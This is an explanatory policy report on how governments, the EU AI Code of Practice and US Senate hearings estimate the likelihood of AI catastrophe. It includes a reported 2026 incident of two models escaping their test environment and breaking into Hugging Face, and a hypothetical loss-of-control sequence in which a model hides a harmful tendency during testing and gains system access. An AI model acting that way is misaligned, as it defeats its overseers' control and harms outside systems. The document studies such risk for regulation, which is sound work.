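The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit policy institute, to carry out the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), published that October, aimed to estimate likelihoods "where feasible". Its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion.

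They summarise the likelihood of the six threats as follows:

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About 1 in 15,000 a year |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

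Threats other than AI also go without a figure at times, depending partly on who assesses them. The UK government gives a severe pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, while Willis and colleagues describe in words how human behaviour raises the risk and science may reduce it.

Willis and colleagues give a lack of evidence as their first reason for not concentrating on probabilities. AI risk is entirely novel, with little data and little rigorous modelling. Structured expert surveys can sometimes make up for missing data, but they would probably "fall short" for such a new risk. For the foreseeable future, the team would have low confidence in any estimate.

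The second reason is that the threats arise in very different ways. A geologist derives the supervolcano figure from traces of past eruptions, while a figure for AI would rest on opinion. If both appeared in one column, policymakers might compare them as if they were equally reliable. For each threat, the team instead answered the same questions about its causes and consequences, the possible responses and the quality of the evidence. It argues that this helps officials see where they could intervene.

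These are good reasons for not ranking the six threats by probability, but they do not fully explain why AI and nuclear war are treated differently. Willis and colleagues note that both depend on human decisions and call the true probability of nuclear war unknowable, yet they report how widely estimates of it vary. They could have done the same for AI, for which Ord had published his figure in 2020. A range from negligible to over 80% is almost useless as a forecast, but it shows policymakers how deep the disagreement is, which the phrase "deeply uncertain" does not.

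Despite the uncertainty, Willis and colleagues list pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place among the measures that could reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe. But their table of disaster response and recovery measures has no entry for AI, because the ways an AI disaster might unfold are too unclear. For planning, they recommend testing strategies against many plausible scenarios.

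RAND researchers have since used the Delphi method to survey 24 US-based specialists on a narrower question, which ways of reducing the probability of an AI catastrophe are most promising (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). People can agree that a law would reduce this probability without agreeing on the probability itself, but they would need a rough idea of it to decide how much the law should cost.

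### Precedent, adversaries and time span

Precedent partly explains why some threats are given numbers and others are not. RAND's firmest figures are for volcanoes and asteroids, which have left geological evidence. But the UK government also scores the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has never led to a nuclear war. Analysts can evidently estimate the likelihood of unprecedented events when they consider it useful.

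Estimating likelihood is easier when there is an identifiable adversary. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC divided attackers into three groups, from highly capable states to novice criminals, and considered the intentions, skills and resources of each. Nobody can assess an AI system that does not exist yet in this way. According to the House of Lords Library, when the head of MI5 raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control in 2025, he said he would choose his words carefully "given the risk of hype and scaremongering". But an adversary cannot be a requirement, because governments also estimate the likelihood of floods and heatwaves.

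The cases differ more clearly in time span, at least for dangers that people create. The UK government and the NCSC look no more than about five years ahead, while RAND was asked about 30 years and Ord chose 100. Over a few years, analysts can assume that much of the world will stay the same. Volcanoes are an exception because their behaviour changes so slowly that a rate from the distant past remains useful.

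Officials could estimate the chance of a loss of control of AI in the next five years, just as they do for a pandemic. They would need a specific event to assess, and the science department's AI risk register already contains scenarios. The remaining difficulty, which Willis and colleagues identify, is that the evidence is too thin to narrow the range. A range wide enough to include most expert opinion, such as anything below 25%, would be of little use to emergency planners. To publish a single band from the register, officials would have to decide which experts to believe.

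## The EU Code of Practice: developers must estimate probability and severity

The European Union leaves risk estimates to AI developers rather than choosing between experts itself. Under the EU's AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice, a developer such as Google or OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the harm its own model could cause, then explains to a regulator why the risk is acceptable.

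### How the duty arises

Article 3 of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. It defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

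Under *Article 55*, providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention probability, but the Act's definition of risk includes both probability and severity, so providers have to consider both when they assess a risk. *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these duties, adds that providers should assess systemic risks continuously.

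The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in a statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to limit the rules to frontier models.

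The Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how companies should assess a systemic risk, which the Act does not. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a European technical standard exists. Other companies have to show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means".

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them worked on the Safety and Security chapter, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs. Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report, which gives no probability for loss of control, whereas the Code requires companies to estimate one. The two approaches are compatible because the report summarises what researchers think about AI in general, while a company under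 the Code assesses a particular model that it can test.

### From a list of risks to a risk model

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out steps that a signatory completes before putting a model on the market. The signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept.

The next step is to identify the risks. The company compiles a list from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then works out which of them are systemic. Whatever it finds, it must include four specified risks:

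- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory therefore cannot leave out loss of control because its staff find the idea implausible or because the evidence is thin. This rule is firmer than the one the UK government follows for its register. However, the Code defines loss of control broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whereas the 2026 International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. If engineers spent an afternoon unable to shut down a model, the incident would arguably meet the Code's definition but not the report's.

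For each risk, the company writes scenarios and collects what the Code calls model-independent information. This can come from research literature, incident databases, expert panels or forecasts of general trends. Signatories could use surveys like those of the Forecasting Research Institute here, but they don't have to.

The company also evaluates the model itself. It can use sets of questions, simulated tasks, adversarial testing or uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. Testers have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's full abilities, since a poorly designed test could make a dangerous model look harmless. They also test without a fixed list of questions, to look for unexpected behaviour.

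Evaluations measure what an AI model can do, but harm also depends on other factors. The company therefore builds a risk model, a structured account of the steps by which the AI model could lead to harm. If tests show that an AI model can find flaws in industrial software, the risk model has to cover who might use this ability, what else they would need and what damage they could do.

### What counts as an estimate

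The duty to estimate comes in Measure 3.4, which opens: "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." A company has to do this for every systemic risk it has identified. Samwald and colleagues allow it to express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and accept quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates. They give three examples:

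| Format | Example in the Code |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | A percentage range and a range of damage in euros |

The Code of Practice gives no example of a semi-quantitative estimate. The term usually refers to numbered scores that stand for broader judgements, such as the UK register's impact scores from 1 to 5.

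A company can therefore comply with this measure without giving a percentage. A score of "moderate" does not separate probability from severity, so it could describe a frequent nuisance or a very rare disaster. The matrix separates them, but the Code has no scale that ties its words to numbers. British and American intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for different probability ranges, and a company could use it for a probability of 2%.

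Two provisions slightly limit this freedom. Signatories must use risk estimation methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If leading companies began to publish well-founded percentages, a competitor might find it harder to defend a rating of "moderate" with no number attached. Signatories also accept that the Code's purpose should guide its interpretation. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would find it hard to reject a score merely because it is verbal, since the Code gives a verbal score as an example.

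The measure sets no period for the probability either. A 2% chance of harm per year comes to about 18% over ten years, so two companies that both report 2% may mean very different things. The measure also sets no fixed unit of severity, whereas several US states have written thresholds in deaths or dollars into law.

Even a verbal estimate goes further than most official statements on loss of control. A company that writes "unlikely" has to defend its own judgement, whereas the International AI Safety Report can simply note that experts disagree.

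### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to release

After estimating a risk, the company decides whether it is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define tiers, or measurable levels of risk. The Code of Practice requires companies to define these tiers by what a model can do. They may also include the model's tendencies or their own risk estimates, but don't have to. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

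The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if the model can complete 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. It might set the limit at 35%, because users could find ways to improve the model after release, the testers could have missed something, or attackers could disable the safeguards. The margin should also allow for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A company whose earlier models turned out more capable than its tests suggested would have reason to leave a wider margin.

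Signatories can proceed only if they find both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise they have to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

Numbers would be particularly useful for judging overall risk. If a model has four independent ways of causing a disaster, each with a 1% chance per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A company might accept each risk separately but reject the total. It cannot combine four capability tiers or four scores of "moderate" in the same way.

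The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk. Each company sets its own criteria and has to justify them. It must take its estimates into account when deciding whether to release a model, but it can base that decision mainly on capability tests, so the probability it gives may have little influence.

Each signatory's report to the AI Office includes its estimates, risk modelling results, assumptions, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The Office should receive the report before the model reaches the market. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore tell the Office that it estimates a 3% chance of a catastrophe and publish only a high-level description of the result.

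### How the wording changed between March and July 2025

The chairs and vice-chairs revised the Code several times. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The European Commission dates the second draft to 19 December 2024. The third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has ten.

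The rules on numbers changed more than once. The second draft would have made companies define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed this requirement because, according to a note in the third draft, it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also dropped performance indicators, several of which they considered "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose.

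The third draft still favoured numbers, as a comparison with the final text shows:

| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies estimate | "The level of systemic risk" | Probability and severity of harm |
| Preference for numbers | Yes, "where possible and appropriate" | None |
| Quantitative risk indicators | Best efforts for the main risks | Not in the estimation measure |
| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, outcomes, expected harm or risk estimates | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
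| Forecasts of capabilities | In numbers where possible | Time ranges or probability distributions suggested |

Under the March wording, a company that gave its estimate only in words would have had to argue that a number was impossible or inappropriate. The July wording removed this requirement.

The March draft would not have guaranteed that companies gave probabilities, though. One of its examples of an acceptable result was a collection of test results, and a test score is a number but not a probability of harm. Another was a statement that a model has an "X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses", which is much closer to what an insurer would want. The final text is clearer about what a company has to estimate but requires less precision.

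In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but do not explain this change. The notes to the third draft contain a likely reason. Commenters on the second draft had argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The drafters accepted this point when they narrowed the duty to forecast, and it applies equally to estimates of harm.

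### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1(2)(c) also requires signatories to estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They must make a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers.

Suppose a company has four tiers for cyber attacks and its best model is in tier 2. The company has to estimate when it will have a model in tier 3. It could answer "between March and December 2028", or give a probability distribution, such as 20% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. It has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and may use surveys or forecasts that it produced together with other companies.

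According to the third draft, the estimates are meant to help companies prepare safeguards in time. For example, if a company has a 20% chance of reaching tier 3 within a year and the safeguards for that tier take 18 months to build, it should already have started building them.

This forecast is easier to check than an estimate of catastrophe. Within a few years, it will be clear whether the company has a model in tier 3. If the company makes many such forecasts, the AI Office can see whether its models regularly reach a tier earlier than forecast. In March, the drafters wanted companies to refine and validate their forecasts over time, such as by comparing them with historical trends. The final measure on updating frameworks omits this, which seems a pity, because a record of past forecasts would be some of the best evidence of whether to trust a company's other estimates.

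Even an accurate forecast of this kind has limits. The company chooses where each tier begins and partly controls how soon it reaches that tier. The forecast also covers only capability, so a 60% chance of reaching tier 3 by 2028 is one input to the probability of a disaster, and the other inputs could be far smaller.

### A worked example

How a risk model leads to an estimate is easier to see with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented.

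A company wants to know how likely criminals are to use its AI model to cause a long blackout in a European city. Its risk model has three steps: the attackers get past the safeguards and obtain useful help, use that help to break into the electricity grid's control systems, and cause a blackout that lasts for days. The probability of each step assumes that the attackers have completed the previous one.

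| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Attackers obtain useful help | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| They break in | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| They cause a long blackout | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Damage per blackout | €0.5 billion | €1 billion | €2 billion |

With the central figures, the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. If the 20 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 3.9%. The expected damage is 20 × 0.002 × €1 billion = €40 million a year.

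If every input takes its low value, the chance of a blackout falls to 0.05%. If every input takes its high value, it rises to about 80%. A range that wide would help nobody, but both ends assume that the company has made all its mistakes in the same direction. It can learn more by changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their central values:

| Input changed | Chance of a blackout per year | Expected damage per year |
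|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2.0–7.7% | €20–80 million |
| Useful help | 0.4–18% | €4–200 million |
| Break-in | 2.0–7.7% | €20–80 million |
| Blackout | 2.0–7.7% | €20–80 million |
| Damage | 3.9% | €20–80 million |

The uncertainty about useful help matters most because the company knows much less about how often its safeguards will fail than about anything else in the risk model. This is also the step it can best investigate, for example by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards for a month. If the results narrowed the range for this step from 1–50% to 5–20%, the range for the probability of a blackout would shrink from 0.4–18% to 2.0–7.7%.

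The result also depends on assumptions that do not appear in the table, such as that attempts are independent. In practice, attackers share methods. If the 10% is instead the chance that somebody finds a way around the safeguards that works for everyone that year, the chance of at least one blackout falls slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, but the chance of two or more rises from about 0.07% to 0.6%. That increase matters because two blackouts at once could do much more than twice the damage of one.

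Some of the risk may exist without the AI model. If the same attackers would break in 4% of the time without its help, the model accounts for six of the 10 percentage points in the table. The company would need the 4% figure to estimate the model's contribution, and could not get it by testing the model alone.

Under the Code, the company could report the outcome as "0.4–18%" and "€0.5–2 billion", as "unlikely" and "high", or as "moderate". Even from a verbal answer, the AI Office would learn something about the reasoning, because the company must also describe the results of its risk modelling. But only the numerical version would let officials replace an input they doubted and see how the answer changed.

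Loss of control fits this method less well because there are no repeated attempts to count and experts disagree about the steps. A company could still write down a possible sequence, such as a model developing a harmful tendency, concealing it during testing and gaining access to important systems. Most of the probabilities would be judgements based on little testing, and the range would probably be wider than in the earlier example.

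### The case for making developers do it

EU lawmakers gave developers this duty before drafting of the Code began. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had to decide what a good assessment would involve, and several of the reasons for their choices also support leaving the assessment to the companies.

A developer has the model months before anyone else. It knows how it trained the model, can test versions without safeguards, and can later monitor the model's use. The chairs and vice-chairs expect developers' reports to give the AI Office "unique information" about risk management. An official without access to the model would have to guess figures that the developer could measure, such as how often the safeguards in the example fail.

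The developer can also reduce the risk, whereas ministers who learn that a volcano has a one in 15,000 chance of erupting can only prepare for it. A developer that finds a 10% chance of attackers getting past its safeguards can strengthen the safeguards before release and recalculate the risk.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine and do not recertify it for each vehicle that uses it. Thousands of products may rely on one AI model, and most of the companies that make those products could not assess the model's dangers themselves.

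Samwald and colleagues give a further reason for letting companies choose their methods. They describe how best to manage these risks as an "evolving challenge" and want companies to improve on existing practice. A fixed formula might have made results easier for the AI Office to compare, but they would probably have been poor if the formula was wrong.

### Objections from industry and civil society

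Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is heading in the wrong direction on AI (Kroet, 2025). The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). During drafting, other companies complained that detailed requirements would lock in practices that were changing quickly.

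The last complaint is partly fair as a criticism of detailed rules for testing and security, but it is hard to apply to the final estimation measure, which allows almost any format and lets the company choose the method. Industry's better argument is that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities. A company can test whether its model finds software flaws, but police and intelligence agencies know more about how many criminals will attack the electricity grid next year. The Code allows companies to consult experts and outside research but does not give them access to secret intelligence, so a government would be better placed to estimate some inputs.

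*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the civil society group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the draft's main list of risks left out discrimination and privacy, although the AI Act explicitly covers fundamental rights. The final text partly addresses this by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. But neither is one of the four risks that all signatories must assess.

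A company always has to estimate the risk of loss of control, but it may not have to estimate the risks of discrimination and privacy breaches, even though these have already happened many times and it could base its estimates partly on past cases. The evidence for loss of control is much weaker, so the compulsory estimates will tend to be among the least reliable. The drafters may have thought severity more important than ease of measurement, which would be a reasonable choice.

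Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed the evidence criteria in the estimation measure, including the use of past incidents. It criticised the list of risks, placing two of them among the "most problematic" categories, and worried about the effect on smaller organisations. The final Code lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports, and its drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to very few companies.

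Perhaps the most obvious worry is that a company has a financial interest in the answer. If it has spent billions of euros on a model, its staff will be under pressure to find the risk acceptable, and a small change to one or two inputs can make it look so. In the invented example, lowering the chance of useful help from 10% to 5% would halve the expected damage, and an outsider might not notice the change.

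The Code offers some protection against this. Companies must in many cases give independent evaluators access to their models, and they cannot retaliate against those who publish critical findings responsibly. They must also explain their assumptions to the AI Office. Whether this is enough depends largely on whether the AI Office has the staff to question what it receives. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

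### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many signatories probably do not make models advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply, so the number that must produce estimates under the Code is likely smaller than the list suggests.

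The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatories have formed a taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it.

Meta and other companies that did not sign the Code still have to assess systemic risks if the Act covers their models. They don't have to follow Measure 3.4 or use its formats, but the Act's definition of risk still applies to them. An assessment that ignored probability would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

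The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026; Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to correct problems. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

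In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform on their own. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Officials can compare an incident like this with a company's estimates. A single case would not prove that the company was wrong to call such a break-in "unlikely", but the AI Office could ask which steps in the risk model had failed, what probability the company had given each, and whether it had since changed its figures for other models. A company that had never written down any figures would find the last two questions hard to answer.

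## Legislative hearings: individual estimates given as testimony

Legislative committees can ask people who study AI how likely an AI catastrophe is, and record their estimates without deciding whether they are right. The House of Lords recorded Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI in this way. In the US Senate, the most explicit exchanges about p(doom) have taken place outside formal hearings, in one case in private.

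### The Judiciary hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, raised the possibility of human extinction in his opening remarks. He credited the witnesses with "objective, fact-based views" on the dangers, although much of what they said about the future was judgement.

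The senators wanted to know how soon the dangers would arrive and what Congress should do about them. None seems to have asked how likely a catastrophe was, and the witnesses mostly gave timeframes. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. He expected the danger from truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later. Bengio thought human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

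Amodei gave the senators a date but no probability. He called the risk "substantial", which could mean 10% or 60%. He did tell them that if nobody could measure the risks, regulation would "all be a rubber stamp". He has since put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%.

Bengio came closest to giving a probability. He said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100", though it would not bring the risk to zero. He did not say how likely a rogue AI would be without regulation, so senators could not tell from this figure how much risk regulation would remove. If the chance is 20% without regulation, dividing it by 100 leaves 0.2%, a reduction of almost 20 percentage points. If the chance is only 0.1%, the same regulation reduces it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

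Russell took his risk figures from nuclear power. As he recalled it, designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and the standard later tightened to once in a million years and then once in 10 million. He said AI researchers were only beginning to develop the understanding needed for such guarantees. He estimated the economic value of human-level AI at 14 quadrillion dollars or more, but in his opening remarks he gave no comparable figure for the danger.

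### Schumer asks for a number

Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, did not think the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was enough for AI. He organised a series of closed-door forums instead. The forum on 6 December 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios".

According to people in the room, Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quotes one participant who found this "kind of surreal" and said the answers varied widely or people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed the subject had come up but would not give his own figure.

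The question does not appear in Schumer's prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). He promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" that was not meant to cause panic, and he asked participants to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. A percentage is at least concrete, so it would have met his request better than another metaphor.

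Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reports that he found the panel calmer than the public warnings. The participants who spoke to Axios did not disclose the figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether "calmer" meant 5% instead of 20% or 0.1% instead of 5%.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) began his list of agreed points by saying that AI has enormous potential but, if left unchecked, "poses both immediate and long-term risks". People could agree with this while assigning very different probabilities to those risks.

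### Three written statements

The participants also submitted written statements, which Schumer's office published. Malo Bourgon, Stuart Russell and Hodan Omaar expressed very different levels of worry in theirs, but none gave a probability of catastrophe.

Malo Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, gave the most alarming of the three statements. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of developing such AI before solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. He did not consider the AI systems of 2023 an existential threat.

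Bourgon's wording varies within the statement. In his summary, he writes that a loss of control "will result" if people build smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding. Two pages later, he calls it "the likely outcome" without strong global checks on development. The first phrase implies near certainty, while the second might mean 60%. Even "most likely" need not mean more than half, because with three possible outcomes, the most likely one could have a probability of 40%. Bourgon asked Congress to consider very strong measures, including a power to stop dangerous projects and an international coalition that would forbid smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. A senator weighing these proposals might reasonably have wanted to know what probability Bourgon had in mind.

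In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell concluded that further development towards human-level AI, with current levels of safety and understanding, "presents an unacceptable risk". This verdict combines the likelihood of a catastrophe, its severity and how much danger people should have to bear, so it does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

Russell mainly proposed that developers be required to demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. This would not require Congress to estimate the probability. The European Union's Code of Practice later moved toward his proposal by making companies assess their own models. But a regulator would still have to decide how safe is safe enough, and Russell admitted that "safe" was too poorly defined to serve as a legal requirement. As a start, he proposed removing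 systems that cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

Hodan Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was the sceptic in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*. She objected to the popular phrase "God-like AI", which she thought conveyed a narrative more than facts. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she argued that halting physics research to avoid the possibility would have been misguided.

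The comparison is a fair reason to be wary of dramatic language, but it is weak evidence about AI. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than colliders produce for billions of years without destroying it, whereas there is no comparable record for machines more intelligent than people.

Omaar wrote that some experts warned of the danger and others dismissed it, and that policymakers were "unable to know which group is right about the future". She did not conclude that they could ignore it. She thought they first needed to understand better how a catastrophe might happen, because it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for human-level AI and raise the alarm if anyone built it. If she was right that the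 scenarios were unclear, Schumer asked his question too early, because the people answering it would have been thinking of different events.

| | Worst outcome discussed | Likelihood | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgon | Human extinction | "Most likely outcome" | Smarter-than-human AI arrives before alignment is solved |
| Russell | Catastrophe, up to extinction | "Unacceptable risk" | Development continues with current safety and understanding |
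| Omaar | Extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential | Experts disagree | Somebody builds "God-like AI" |

### Sanders' panel of April 2026

In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, asked four researchers whether people like Geoffrey Hinton were exaggerating when they gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), calls the session a hearing of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), but it appears to have been Sanders' own event. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a panel of about 75 minutes that he convened on 29 April and that was broadcast live from the Capitol. *Strengthening AI Governance and International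 Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua University institute that employs one of the speakers, calls it a public meeting that Sanders "convened and chaired". Sanders was not the HELP committee's chair. In a speech that February, published in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, he called himself its ranking member, meaning its senior member from the minority side.

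The difference affects how much weight the answers deserve. At a committee hearing, both parties usually have some say in choosing the witnesses, and hostile senators can question them. Sanders picked the speakers himself and asked the questions about probability. A reader who believed the AI-written summary would think a Senate committee had taken testimony on extinction.

The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, a newsletter about China, contains these estimates:

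| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, quoted by Sanders | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | None mentioned |
| Max Tegmark | "A lot higher than 20%" | The end of "civilization as we know it" | AI remains completely unregulated |
| David Krueger | Above 50% | Not specified | "If we don't do anything" |
| Zeng Yi | None | Catastrophic risk | Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe |

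Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused Hinton and others of "sugarcoating" the danger. He said he based his opinion on a paper his group had published at a leading AI conference, but he explained his reasoning with an analogy, inviting listeners to visit the zoo and notice which species is in the cages. Krueger, of the University of Montreal, gave an even higher estimate, and Sanders replied, "That is very comforting." Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that the danger was serious but talked about the lack of scientific evidence for safety. Sanders asked the fourth speaker, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, about international cooperation instead. Xue said there was so little of it partly because AI risks are so uncertain.

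Tegmark and Krueger estimated the risk if governments do nothing. Their estimates are more relevant to a legislature than an unconditional figure because they describe the danger that legislators could reduce. To judge a particular law, legislators would also need an estimate of the risk with that law in force.

Krueger supported his figure by saying that multiple surveys showed "most AI experts" giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, which shares Krueger's concerns, reports that 48% of respondents to one well-known 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. That share is striking, but it is not a majority.

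The event drew plenty of criticism, mainly for including scientists from China, while the numbers attracted much less attention. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen among the critics.

### Hubinger's estimate reaches Congress

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly supported him. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade." This is one employee's opinion, posted on social media rather than given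 under oath.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains why the figure shocked people. Those inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft, medicines and reactors. Spread evenly over a decade, 10% comes to about 1% a year, roughly 100,000 times the accident rate of one in 10 million years that Russell mentioned to the Senate in 2023.

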